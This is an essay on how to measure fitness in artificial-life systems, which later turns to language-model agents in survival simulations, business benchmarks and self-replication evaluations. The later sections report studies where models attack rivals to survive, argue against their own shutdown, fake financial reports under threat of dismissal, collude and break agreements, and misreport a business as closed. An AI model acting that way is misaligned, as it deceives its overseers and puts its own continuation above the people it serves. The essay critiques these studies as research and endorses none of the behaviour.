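This estimates reproductive fitness as a disposition. The same organism's realized fitness in a population also depends on chance and on its interactions with other organisms, which a solitary test leaves out. The omission mattered little in Mirmomeni and colleagues' experiments, because resources never ran out, so one organism's calculations didn't deprive another of them.

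Whether an organism is measured alone or among others can matter a great deal. Some Avida experiments include parasites that run on their host's energy, so a parasite grown alone would score zero even if it does well among hosts. The hosts' scores could mislead too. Suppose host X scores 1.0 alone and host Y scores 0.6, but parasites can infect only X and take 80% of its energy. X's rate then falls to 0.2, and Y outgrows it.

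### Competition assays

An experimenter can include some of these interactions by growing two types together. According to Fink and Manhart (2024), the classic way to measure a mutation's effect on fitness is to have the mutant compete with its ancestor in the same culture.

The same test works for digital organisms. Suppose someone puts 100 copies of A and 100 copies of B into one virtual dish and later counts 1,600 of A and 800 of B. The ratio of their growth rates is

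$$\frac{\ln(1600/100)}{\ln(800/100)} = \frac{\ln 16}{\ln 8} \approx 1.33$$

A doubled four times while B doubled three times, a ratio of 1.33. Biologists often call this ratio relative fitness. It differs from a type's growth factor divided by the population's average, although here both equal 1.33, because A grew 16-fold and the whole population 12-fold. If both types kept growing at the same rates for twice as long, the ratio of growth rates would still be 1.33, but A's growth factor divided by the average would rise to 1.6.

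The ratio of growth rates is misleading when both types are shrinking. If A falls from 100 copies to 50 while B falls from 100 to 25, the ratio is 0.5, which makes A look worse even though it lost fewer copies. Subtracting B's growth rate from A's avoids this, since the difference is positive whenever A does better.

The less fit type can still win a single assay by chance, especially if the assay starts with only a few copies. If A wins ten separate assays out of ten, luck is a poor explanation, because two equally fit types would produce that result in about one of every 1,024 sets of ten assays. Running A against copies of itself that carry a harmless label also helps, because the spread of those results shows how far apart two identical types can end up by chance. If success depends on which type is common, the experimenter needs to start the assay from several proportions, since A might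 have an advantage only when it is rare.

### Testing a trait

A competition assay can show that A is fitter than B without showing which of A's traits is responsible. Mirmomeni and colleagues tested individual traits with the Price equation, which splits the change in a trait's average value into two parts:

$$\bar{w}\,\Delta\bar{z} = \mathrm{cov}(w,z) + E(w,\Delta z)$$

Here *z* is the value of the trait, *w* is the number of offspring, and a bar means an average over the population. The first term on the right is positive if organisms with more of the trait leave more offspring. The second term is the average change in the trait from parent to offspring, for example through mutation, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

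Suppose two organisms have a trait and leave three offspring each, while two others lack it and leave one each. The first term is 0.5. If every offspring resembles its parent, the share with the trait rises from 50% to 75%. But if mutation removes the trait from two of the six offspring that would have inherited it, the second term is −0.5 and the share stays at 50%. Someone who looked only at the share would wrongly conclude that the trait makes no difference, because mutation cancels the effect of selection.

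Mirmomeni and colleagues therefore looked for a gap between the two terms. They compared three traits: how much information a genome holds about its environment, the genome's length, and a neutral marker they designed to have no effect on success. The gap was large for information and small for length, and the marker showed no sign of selection. The marker is a valuable control because any trait can be more common among successful parents by chance.

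The result for information is less surprising than it looks, because the researchers had to calculate a genome's information from estimates of the fitness of every version of it that differs by one mutation. A trait calculated from fitness estimates is more likely to be related to fitness than one measured independently, such as length.

### Evolutionary activity and the neutral shadow

These tests require an investigator to know which types or traits to compare. In a long experiment, thousands of genotypes may appear and vanish, and the investigator may not know which ones matter. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard devised statistics for this situation, based on the idea that useful innovations tend to persist.

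Bedau, Snyder and colleagues (1997), in *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems*, give each component of a system a counter. A component can be a genotype in a simulation or a family of species in the fossil record. Its activity, $a_i(t)$, is the total time it has existed so far, or zero if it no longer exists. The cumulative activity *A* and mean activity *Ā* of the whole system are

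$$A(t) = \sum_i a_i(t), \qquad \bar{A}(t) = \frac{A(t)}{D(t)}$$

where the diversity, *D*, is the number of components present. If three genotypes exist at step 100, and they appeared at steps 0, 60 and 95, their activities are 100, 40 and 5. The cumulative activity is 145 and the mean is about 48. A high mutation rate can raise diversity and lower activity, since many genotypes appear but few last.

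A mean of 48 is hard to interpret without knowing how long genotypes would last by luck. To find out, Bedau and colleagues built neutral versions of their simulations. One of the original simulations, Evita, consists of self-copying programs on a grid, where programs can gain an advantage only by copying faster. The researchers recorded how many births and mutations occurred at each step of a normal run, then ran a neutral version with the same numbers of each but chose at random which program reproduced. In the neutral version, a genotype is inherited but has no effect on reproduction, so it can spread only by chance.

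Later writers call such a population a neutral shadow. If no genotype in the shadow lasts more than 300 steps, but several in the real run last 3,000, random births and deaths are unlikely to explain the difference. Bedau and Packard used this comparison to set a minimum age at which a new component counts as adaptively significant. They then classified systems by whether their adaptive activity was absent, bounded or unbounded.

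Bedau and colleagues found that cumulative activity had risen over the history of life but did not follow the same trend in their two simulations. They took this as evidence that the simulations differed in kind from natural evolution. But they built neutral versions only of the simulations. Without one for the fossil record, it is harder to rule out other reasons for the rise, such as better records of recent families.

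### Fitness Transmission

A neutral shadow controls for luck in who reproduces at each step, but not for luck that lasts over many steps. Suppose a company gives a few randomly chosen software agents free servers for a year. Those agents will outlast any in a shadow that picks the parent for each birth independently at random, and copies of their code will spread, even though nothing in the code helped them.

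Miconi (2007) built two systems in *The Road to Everywhere* to demonstrate this problem. Each had 100 individuals, and in every generation he replaced ten of them with mutated copies of survivors. In the first system, a randomly chosen half of the population was "favoured" at any time, and these individuals were five times as likely as the rest to be chosen to survive and to reproduce. Each kept this status for up to 1,000 generations. In the second, every individual received a random fitness at birth, whatever its genome. Neither system involved natural selection, because success didn't depend on anything that offspring could inherit. Yet both had much higher activity than their shadows, and their longest-lived genotypes lasted about ten times as long as those in the shadows.

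Miconi concluded that activity statistics are useful for studying innovation in a system known to evolve by natural selection, but can't establish that a system evolves this way. He proposed testing for natural selection with Fitness Transmission, the correlation between the reproductive success of parents and their children. If parents succeed because of traits that their children inherit, the children should also tend to do better than average. In the lottery example, the children shouldn't do better than average, because they don't inherit the free servers.

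The calculation requires only a family tree with dates of birth. Miconi counts each individual's grandchildren instead of its children, so that a parent doesn't get credit for having many sterile offspring. When he compares a parent with its child, he counts only the parent's grandchildren that were born after the child. Otherwise, a parent that reproduced in a nearly empty world would have an unfair advantage over a child that grew up in a crowded one.

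The child's own children are also the parent's grandchildren, so the two counts would rise together even if reproduction were completely random. Miconi therefore also adjusts the parent's count to make the two independent. He then calculates the correlation separately for each period of the run. He expects it to be weak, since chance affects every individual and most traits have small effects. A weak correlation that persists across periods is therefore better evidence of selection than a single high value.

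Fitness Transmission can detect selection even in a population that isn't changing. Horseshoe crabs have looked much the same for 200 million years, partly because crabs that differ too much from the norm do worse. A similar process in a simulation would still produce a correlation between the fitness of parents and that of their children. The measure would be zero if there were no genetic variation, so it can miss stabilising selection so strong that no mutant survives and the remaining individuals are all alike. Miconi used Fitness Transmission to detect the start of adaptive evolution in Evosphere, a simulated planet where virtual creatures move, fight and reproduce freely.

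The measure has a weakness when parents and children share good surroundings. If robots build their successors beside themselves, a parent near a charging station will tend to have successful children near the same station, even if their designs are no better than those of other robots. An experimenter can prevent this by placing each new robot at a random location.

### Comparing population sizes

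A correlation between parents and children shows that selection is happening, but not how much adaptation it has produced. Fletcher, Zwick and Bedau measured this in *Dependence of Adaptability on Environmental Structure in a Simple Evolutionary Model* by how many more agents an environment can support once they have adapted to it.

The agents live on a grid and eat whatever food they land on. They die if their energy runs out and reproduce once they have stored enough. An agent's genome is a table that specifies one move for each pattern of food the agent can sense nearby. There is no fitness function, so the size of the population depends on how well its members find food. But even agents that move at random will sometimes land on food, and an environment might support quite a few of them.

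To subtract those, Fletcher and colleagues ran a reference population with the same bodies and genomes but useless senses. Its agents perceived a random pattern of food at every step, so they couldn't evolve a good response to their real surroundings. Adaptability is then

$$\text{adaptability} = \frac{N_{\max} - N_{\text{ref}}}{N_{\text{ref}}}$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the size at which the reference population settles, and $N_{\max}$ is the largest size at which the normal one settles when the experimenter varies the mutation rate. If 1,200 adapted agents can live where only 300 random ones could, adaptability is 3. Varying the mutation rate matters because selection has no new behaviours to work with if there are no mutations, while at the maximum rate offspring inherit nothing useful. Populations were largest at a low rate between these extremes.

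Fletcher and colleagues expected adaptability to be highest when the patterns of food were moderately varied. As expected, adaptability was zero where food was spread evenly and almost zero where it was scattered at random. Most environments in between, where the amount of food rose and fell in waves, also fitted the prediction. But adaptability was highest in an environment with fairly low variety. Its food peaks were close together, so each pattern an agent sensed reliably indicated which jump would take it to the top of a peak. Fletcher and colleagues concluded that adaptability also depends on how ambiguous the signals are and how much an agent can gain by following them.

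A later experiment with a similar model shows why population size can be more informative than growing one agent alone. Bedau (2001), in *Dynamics of the Environment for Adaptation in Static Resource Models*, scattered 100 small blocks of food, each with nine sites, across a desert. Agents survived by jumping around a block in a fixed cycle. A cycle of *n* sites can hold at most *n* − 1 agents, because one site must be empty for the first agent to jump into. In a typical run, the population first used two-site cycles, which allow at most 100 agents in total. A three-site cycle appeared at about step 75,000, a five-site one at about 150,000 and a six-site one at about 200,000. Each spread to the other blocks, raising the limit to 200, then 400, then 500.

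All these agents reproduce at the same rate, whichever cycle they follow, so measuring each kind's early growth from one agent on an empty block would show no difference. The longer cycle wins because a block full of agents that follow it holds more agents and sends more offspring to other blocks.

Population size is a useful measure of adaptation only if the agents' success determines it. Mirmomeni and colleagues limited their main Avida populations to 400 organisms, so the size of those populations would not have measured adaptation. Likewise, if a farm buys 50 robots, that number doesn't depend on how well they work.

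### Cutting the link between agent and environment

The idea of a reference population without working senses can also be used to test a single agent. An agent may do well because it responds to its surroundings, or because the surroundings are easy. To separate the two, *Measuring fitness effects of agent-environment interactions* (McGregor and Mediano, 2018) takes an agent's actual fitness and subtracts the fitness it would have if its causal links to its surroundings were cut. The difference, averaged over a range of environments, is the value of the changes that the environment causes in the agent.

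They illustrate the measure with a simple Markov chain, a model in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present state. In an invented example of the same kind, the weather is either calm or stormy, and each hour there is a 90% chance that it stays the same. A weeding robot looks at the current weather and decides whether to work or shelter for the next hour. The fitness function gives it 1 point for working in a calm hour or sheltering in a stormy one, and 0 otherwise.

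A robot that responds sensibly to its surroundings scores an average of 0.9 points per hour, working half the time and sheltering the other half. To remove the link between its surroundings and its actions, we toss a coin to decide whether it works or shelters, which keeps the same mix. Its average falls to 0.5, so its responses are worth 0.4 points per hour.

| Robot | Average score | Score with the link cut | Value of its responses |
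|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Works after calm, shelters after storms | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Always works | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Works after storms, shelters after calm | 0.1 | 0.5 | −0.4 |

If 90% of all hours were calm, the robot that always works would score 0.9, the same as the sensible robot in the table. The value of its responses would still be zero, because it does the same thing in any weather. Its high score would come from a fixed habit that happens to suit an easy environment.

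We can test for a causal link without a fitness function. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) proposes intervening at random on one side of the boundary between agent and environment and measuring how much the responses on the other side differ. We could, for example, send the robot a false "calm" or "storm" signal at random. The paper's measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 if the robot responds to both signals in the same way and 1 bit if its responses to them never overlap. But the first and third robots in the table would both score 1 bit, although one responds well and the other badly, so we need a fitness function to tell them apart.

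The choice of fitness function affects the result too. Suppose fitness measures only survival, and the robot is safe except when it works in a storm. The sensible robot then scores 0.95, or 0.75 with the link cut, so its responses add 0.2 to its score instead of 0.4. A robot that never leaves its shelter now gets a perfect score, though its responses add nothing.

McGregor and Mediano also apply their measure to a simulated protocell, a simple model of a self-maintaining cell. A related paper, *Adaptation is not just improvement over time*, uses a model protocell to argue against the more obvious approach of checking whether an agent's prospects improve. If we describe the agent and its environment by their exact physical states, that approach can imply that all organisms are maladaptive on average.

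Suppose a protocell in a certain state can expect to last another 100 steps, allowing for everything it is likely to do, including finding food. One step later, its expected remaining life must be 99 steps on average, so its prospects have declined even if every response was excellent. Comparing the protocell with itself at the same moment, but with the causal link cut, avoids this problem.

### Scrambling an agent's information

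Cutting every link shows how much an agent's responses contribute in total, but not how much the agent needs to know. In *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018) measure this by destroying the agent's information a little at a time. They define semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to maintain its own existence.

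For example, some birds hide food and remember where it is. If we moved each bird to a random forest, its memories would no longer match the hiding places, and it would be more likely to starve within a year. The information in its memories therefore helps it survive, which isn't true of any information in a rock or a hurricane. Moving rocks between fields makes almost no difference to how many crumble. Hurricanes need a constant supply of energy, but if we moved one to another patch of warm ocean under cool air, it would be much the same an hour later.

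To put numbers on this, Kolchinsky and Wolpert choose a viability function, *V*. Theirs is high when the system is likely to be in one of a small number of states, as a living body is, and low when it could be in any of a very large number. (Formally, *V* is the negative of the Shannon entropy.) The value of the information is the viability lost when we scramble all of it:

$$\Delta V = V_{\text{actual}} - V_{\text{scrambled}}$$

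The amount of semantic information is the smallest amount that we can leave intact without changing viability.

They demonstrate this with an agent that lives in a row of five locations. It starts in the middle, and food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The agent knows exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits of information. It walks towards the food and eats it once it is at most one location away. If the agent goes without food for too long, it dies.

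When the food is in location 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat immediately, so it doesn't need to know which of the three it is. It needs to know only whether the food is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in the middle. Those possibilities have probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the information needed to distinguish them is

$$2 \times 0.2\log_2 5 + 0.6\log_2\tfrac{5}{3} \approx 1.37 \text{ bits}$$

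About 60% of the agent's information is therefore useful for survival. Scrambling all of it lowers the agent's viability after five steps by about 22 bits. The value of information can also be negative, as it would be for a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

Scrambling one source of information at a time can mislead an experimenter if the agent has a spare. If a robot knows the way to two charging stations and needs only one, scrambling either route may do no harm, even though scrambling both would be fatal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that in such cases there can be more than one smallest set of information that preserves viability.

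Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues (2023) used the method on a more realistic forager in *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents*. Their agent moves in a straight line until its sensor detects food, then turns towards it. The researchers added random error to the turn, ranging from no error to a completely random direction, and used the agent's expected lifetime as the viability function. They ran 10,000 simulations at each of 200 noise levels. Noise had little or no effect on the agent's lifetime up to a threshold, beyond which lifetimes fell sharply.

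Geometry explains the threshold. If a robot detects food 10 metres away and can grab anything within 1 metre of its path, its heading can be off by almost 6 degrees and it will still get the food. On Sowinski and colleagues' measure, that much accuracy takes about 5 bits of information per turn, and a more precise sensor wouldn't help. In Fletcher and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, adaptability fell steadily as noise increased. The noise sometimes replaced everything an agent sensed with a random pattern, so even a little noise caused some completely uninformed moves.

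### Choosing what counts as success

The two papers on semantic information disagree about where viability comes from. Sowinski and colleagues call it endogenous, meaning it arises from the dynamics of the agent and its environment, unlike a goal that an outsider assigns. Kolchinsky and Wolpert say that the scientist chooses the viability function. They defend the choice by arguing that the function can apply to any physical system and that an agent nearly always has to keep existing to achieve anything else.

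Both descriptions fit the forager in part. Once we decide to measure lifetime, the simulation determines how long each agent lives. But someone had to choose lifetime over, say, the amount of food collected, and to decide that an agent with no energy left is dead. Sowinski and colleagues report that their results hold for other versions of the viability function, which makes the exact choice less important for their model. McGregor and Mediano state that their measure is relative to "some fitness function", so it can't be used to discover what that function should be.

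The choice of measure matters most when surviving conflicts with reproducing. Suppose a program searches for free servers, starts two copies of itself on the first one it finds, and then shuts down. If we scrambled its information about which servers are free, it would run longer and leave fewer copies. The information therefore has negative value if we define viability as the program's running time, but positive value if the fitness function counts copies.

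## Measuring language-model agents by survival, earnings and copying

Since 2025, researchers have tested how long language-model agents last in simulated worlds, how much money they make, and whether they can copy themselves onto other computers. These agents are large language models connected to tools so that they can act over many steps. Few of these researchers set out to measure fitness, and some of their most striking results measure what an agent chose to do, which may be only weakly related to how long it lasted or how many copies it left.

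### Foraging, sharing and killing on a grid

In Sugarscape, a simulation that Epstein and Axtell published in 1996, simple agents compete for resources on a grid. Masumori and Ikegami built a similar world for language models in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025). An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 from each food source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can also share energy, kill a neighbour and take its energy, or use 150 units to reproduce. The researchers described these rules to the agents but didn't tell them to survive.

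In one experiment with plentiful food and no sharing or killing, a population of GPT-4o-mini agents grew exponentially for 200 steps with few deaths. This comes close to measuring *r*, the growth rate in an uncrowded environment. Masumori and Ikegami think the growth suggests that the agents have intrinsic reproductive drives, but reproduction was one of only six available actions, so an agent that picked actions at random could also have reproduced once it had enough energy. The researchers compared the agents' movements with a random walk. Comparing the agents' reproduction with that of random agents would show how much of the growth came from the model's decisions.

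Their best-known result comes from a harsher test, in which two agents start side by side with 20 units of energy each in an environment without food. They ran it with eight models and two prompts, the second of which added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game."

| Model | Attacked, original prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, original prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
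| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83.3% | 100% |
| Four other models | 0% | 0% | 0–16.7% | 0–50% |

(For Gemini-2.5-Flash, these are the figures in the paper's table. Its text has the two prompts the other way round.)

Masumori and Ikegami argue that GPT-4o's aggression may reflect a genuine survival instinct, because it mostly disappeared when they added a sentence calling the situation a game. The model may instead be continuing the kind of story the prompt suggests, since starving creatures in stories often fight. The added sentence can't distinguish these explanations, because a model that cared about surviving might also become less aggressive on learning that death was only pretend. The samples also seem small, since every percentage is a multiple of one sixth, as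 six trials per prompt would give. If GPT-4o attacked in five of six trials with one prompt and one of six with the other, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time.

In this world without food, an agent that stays still lasts about 20 steps, and one that takes its neighbour's energy at the start lasts about 40. Attack rate isn't itself a measure of fitness, but these survival times imply that GPT-4o's tendency to attack more often makes it fitter here than Claude-3.5-Haiku. The order would probably reverse in an environment where people decide which agents to keep running.

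In a third test, the researchers told the agents to fetch treasure within 20 steps. When the path was safe, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude-3.5-Haiku always complied. When the path crossed poison and the prompt warned that the agent would die soon after stepping on it, their compliance fell to 33.3%. GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro always complied in both versions. Refusing to cross might show a preference for survival, but it might also reflect a sensible guess that the agent would die before reaching the treasure. Researchers could test which explanation is right by guaranteeing that the agent would reach the treasure before it died.

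### Looking for a drive to survive

A better way to test whether survival depends on instructions is to vary the instructions and see how long populations last. *TerraLingua* (2026), from the Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, reports such an experiment. Each run started with 20 agents on a grid, all using the model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. No agent could live past 100 steps, so a population could outlast that limit only by reproducing. Offspring inherited their parent's personality traits with small mutations. Each version of the experiment had five runs, which ended when the population died out or after 3,000 steps.

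| Version | Average duration (steps) |
|---|---:|
| Brief motivation in the prompt, scarce food | 1,671 |
| Same, but with no motivation, only the rules of the world | 1,590 |
| Same, but with encouragement to be creative | 108 |
| Same, but with a record of the last 20 steps in the prompt | 755 |
| Brief motivation, 20-step record and plentiful food | 419 |

These durations measure the persistence of a lineage, which is how Bouchard defines fitness. Populations without any motivation in the prompt lasted nearly as long as those with it, so the agents didn't need encouragement to eat and reproduce. Most of the creative populations can have left few descendants, since their founders were all dead by step 100. Surprisingly, populations with a longer record to read were short-lived even when food was plentiful. *TerraLingua* attributes this to the load of extra text. If that is right, the prompt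 affects an agent's ability to survive as well as how much it appears to care about surviving.

Agents in the version without motivation still had hints. Each agent saw its remaining energy and lifespan at every step, and its model had already been trained on a great deal of human writing about hunger and death.

Hansen, Tonini and Torrielli (2026), in *The Energy Society*, changed the agents' goal instead. Five small models answered exam questions to earn energy and paid energy for every token (a word or piece of a word) that they generated. The cost of generating *T* tokens with a model of *S* billion parameters was

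$$C = 0.015\,T\,S^{0.5}$$

so 1,000 tokens cost a model with 4 billion parameters 30 units and one with 9 billion 45 units. An agent with no energy left stopped, but others could revive it with a donation. The researchers told every agent that its main motivation was to stay active. In one version they added the goal of maximising its own energy, and in the other the goal of maximising the whole group's.

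With the selfish goal, no agent donated. The three models with about 4 billion parameters stayed active for all 30 rounds in all five runs, while the largest, Qwen3.5-9B, lasted 5.2 rounds on average. With the group goal, one of the small models, Gemma4-E4B, spent 29% of its actions on donations and ran out of energy at least once in 40% of runs. Nearly all donations went to the two largest models, which earned less than half a unit for each unit they spent. If these agents had a drive to stay active, one sentence about the group was enough to override it.

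The experiment measures time to failure, up to a limit of 30 rounds, and energy earned per unit spent. Both depend heavily on how much energy the experiment charges agents. When Hansen and colleagues removed the penalty for size, every agent survived. But that change lowered the charge for 1,000 tokens to 15 units for every model, which halved it even for the small ones. Charging every model the same high rate would have better tested whether the size penalty made the large models fail. Even without the penalty, the large models were still the least efficient, because they generated more tokens.

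Other studies examine whether training text and prompts cause self-preserving behaviour. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on example answers arguing that a shutdown would lose unfinished work and working relationships. The models then argued for their own continued operation in new conversations, most strongly when the examples had presented shutdown as a loss to the model itself. Training text can therefore produce the behaviour, but this doesn't prove that ordinary training text produced it in other models. *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate* (2025) found that longer prompts increased self-preservation language in 10 of 12 models, and interpreted this language as recombined human talk about survival.

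Even if the behaviour does come from human stories, it could still be a drive. A child who learns to fear snakes from a picture book is really afraid of them. It matters more whether the behaviour persists when the prompt no longer evokes those stories. Masumori and Ikegami partly tested this by replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording, which made little difference, but their prompt still said that agents die. A stronger control would rename everything, so that an agent's "blue number" falls as it moves and the agent leaves the grid when the number reaches zero. An agent with a drive to keep running should still protect its blue number, while one that follows stories about starvation should do so much less. A second control would keep the frightening words but make death harmless, for example by restarting the agent at once with its memory intact.

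The same problem is more serious in tests based on dilemmas. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models 1,000 invented situations in which the ethical choice could lead to the model's shutdown. They asked each model to write a "superficial" thought that users would see and an "inner" thought that nobody else would see, and to make a choice in each. GPT-5-Chat made the harmful choice in 0.9% of its superficial thoughts and 92.7% of its inner ones, while Claude-Opus-4.1 did so in 1.5% and 2.9%. Asking for a hidden thought that may differ from the public one practically invites a model to write a character with a secret, so a large gap is weak evidence of a real plan.

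Lu and colleagues also had four models manage a company's accounts under threat of dismissal for repeated losses. None faked a report in the two profitable years. In the third loss-making year, three of the models faked a profit in 80% of runs and the fourth did so in 40%. This is more worrying than a stated preference because the models acted. Repeating the test with the same losses but no threat would show whether the models were protecting themselves or telling the board what it wanted to hear.

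*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (October 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about two earlier studies in which models resisted shutdown or changes to their values. The review calls the evidence weakly positive but not yet enough to distinguish self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenarios trigger.

### Money in place of energy

Running a language model costs money, so an agent's bank balance can serve the same function as a self-sufficient robot's battery charge. Useful work raises the balance, activity lowers it, and the agent stops when the balance reaches zero. Money also lets us compare agents that do different jobs.

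In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried this with real money. From late March 2026, they ran six agents that had no assigned task but could write, publish, send messages and take payments on the internet. They originally planned to run each agent until it had used up a starting balance of $600. None earned enough to keep going. From 9 May, the researchers gave the agents an allowance of $15 a day. In June, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays by one agent, sami. This was the agents' first independent income, equal to eight hours of the allowance.

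All six agents were still running after twelve weeks, but none earned enough to cover its running costs. An animal that can't find enough food starves, whereas an agent that earns too little can keep running because its owner can refill its account at any time. Earnings divided by running costs would be a better measure of self-sufficiency here, and sami's ratio was below 1%.

OpenLife is also a poor test of whether agents want to survive. The software it used came with an instruction not to pursue self-preservation. Masumori and colleagues removed this instruction and told the agents that they were artificial life. Unprompted messages then rose steeply, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the agents' own tendencies from the effects of these changes.

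Simulated businesses allow more controlled comparisons. The best known is *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent runs a vending machine. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet couldn't work out how to stock the machine, announced by email that the business had closed, and then complained that it was still being charged fees. The simulated business was still running and had money in the bank, so an investigator who relied on the agent's report would have wrongly recorded a death.

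Vending-Bench 2, a newer version from the testing company Andon Labs, lasts a simulated year and adds problems such as dishonest suppliers. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is an average over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, an agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten days of fees. Ignoring token charges, an agent that did nothing could stay solvent for more than eight months. Avoiding bankruptcy is therefore a weak test of skill, and the final balance is more informative.

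In a 2026 version of the test, three models ran competing vending machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) adds that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than its rivals.

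This balance isn't comparable with scores from solo runs because it depends on the competitors. An agent that profits by breaking promises needs others that believe them, so it might earn much less against copies of itself. Its invasion fitness would reflect this, but measuring that requires a rule linking money to copies. In most business tests, the winner's profit doesn't lead to extra copies of it, so the balance is at best an indicator of ecological fitness. If an owner started a new copy whenever an agent's balance reached $1,000, profit would increase its reproductive fitness.

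A high balance can also come from an easy market rather than skill, so it is useful to compare agents with a simple program. *AutoVend* (2026) tests agents that manage a network of machines and pay for every restocking visit. Four of the five language-model agents did worse than a fixed set of rules for controlling stock.

When agents run real shops, human help may account for part of their survival. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines in offices, where agents decided what to stock and how much to charge. Andon Labs could help with ordering and restocking for a fee, so this help counted towards the agent's costs. Free help, like the repairs and accounts that OpenLife's researchers provided, would raise measured viability without being counted as a cost.

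Bankruptcy is also much milder than death. An animal that took reckless risks would usually die before it got lucky, but a bankrupt agent's weights are unharmed, and its owner can start another instance with $500 the same day. If the owner cares only about average earnings over many attempts, a reckless agent that usually fails but sometimes makes a fortune could be the best one to run.

### Could a model copy itself?

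The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests models on simplified versions of the skills they would need to replicate without human help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, gives results for 11 tasks. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power and had more trouble with the later stages, copying themselves onto new computers and staying there.

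The Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete several stages in a row undetected. It also had no evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Both findings concern models released by October 2025, so they are too old to show what models of late 2026 can do.

These success rates measure a capability, which is only part of reproductive fitness. Let *a* be the average number of times an agent tries to copy itself during its life, and let *s* be the chance that an attempt produces one working copy. Its lifetime copies are then

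$$R_0 = a\,s$$

Suppose an attempt has four stages, each with an independent 60% chance of success. The whole attempt then succeeds with probability *s* of about 13%, so a lineage would grow only if its members made an average of eight or more attempts each. Raising the success rate at each stage to 90% would increase *s* to about 66%, and two attempts each would be enough. A moderate improvement on separate tasks can therefore move a lineage from decline to growth. If its members never tried, however, $R_0$ would be zero regardless of their skill.

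*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (February 2026) tested whether agents under repeated threats of termination would move to a new deployment without making needless copies. Gemini-2.5-flash-preview made the most surplus copies, with an overuse rate of 80%, but completed the move only 20% of the time. A measure of fitness should count only copies that work and last, because a count of all copies might have ranked this model as the fittest in the test.

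### Share of use and length of service

Today's models spread mainly because people choose to run them, so records of use are the most direct evidence of their reproductive fitness. If each customer request counts as one member of the population, a model's share of all requests is its share of the population. Its relative fitness is the factor by which that share changes, not the size of the share. A model that falls from 60% of requests to 57% in a month has a relative fitness of 0.95, while a newcomer that rises from 2% to 4% has a relative fitness of 2.

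Length of service, the time from a model's release to its retirement, is a measure of the model's viability as a product. A short service can mislead when a company retires a model to replace it with a better one trained from it, because the product line may be thriving.

In June 2026, two of OpenLife's six agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on Gemma 4 26B. The Claude and Gemini models each had a third of the population only because the researchers had set up the agents that way. All four models failed to earn enough to cover their costs, but they remained in service because the researchers kept paying for them. Neither their shares of the population nor their length of service is evidence that any of these models was better than another.

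Replacing an agent's model also shows little about the model's effect if other things change at the same time. In Project Vend, a collaboration between Andon Labs and Anthropic, an agent ran a small shop at a loss. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) reports that business improved in a second phase. But that phase introduced a newer model, new instructions, more tools and new roles together, so it is unclear how much the new model contributed.

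A company could separate these influences with an experiment. Suppose it lets new customers try models M and N without knowing which is which, then asks three randomly chosen groups of them to pick a model. The percentages are invented.

| What the group knows before choosing | Share choosing M |
|---|---:|
| Only how well each model worked for them | 60% |
| The same, plus the models' names | 50% |
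| The same, plus names and prices | 35% |

M does better on its own qualities, but it loses 10 percentage points of share because of its name and another 15 because of its price. Anyone who looked only at sales would think customers preferred N's work. If the company then retired M to free up servers, M's share would fall to zero even though customers' opinions of it hadn't changed.

Price is harder to classify than a name. Part of it reflects how much computing power the model needs, which is a trait of the model just as appetite is a trait of an animal. The rest is the profit margin the company chooses. To compare the models themselves, the company could repeat the experiment with each model priced at its running cost.

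## Forecasting lineages of AI systems that design their successors

Customers and companies decide how many copies of a model run, but an AI system may design its successor. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, notes that AI systems already play a substantial and growing role in designing the next generation. This makes a lineage harder to forecast. Mutations in DNA are mostly small, random and roughly reversible, so an animal's great-grandchildren resemble it. An AI system could design a successor that has little in common with it, and so could that successor. The number of copies a model leaves this year is therefore a poor predictor of its later descendants' success, which depends on how well each generation designs the next.

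In this section, fitness means absolute fitness per generation.

### The Price equation and Fisher's theorem

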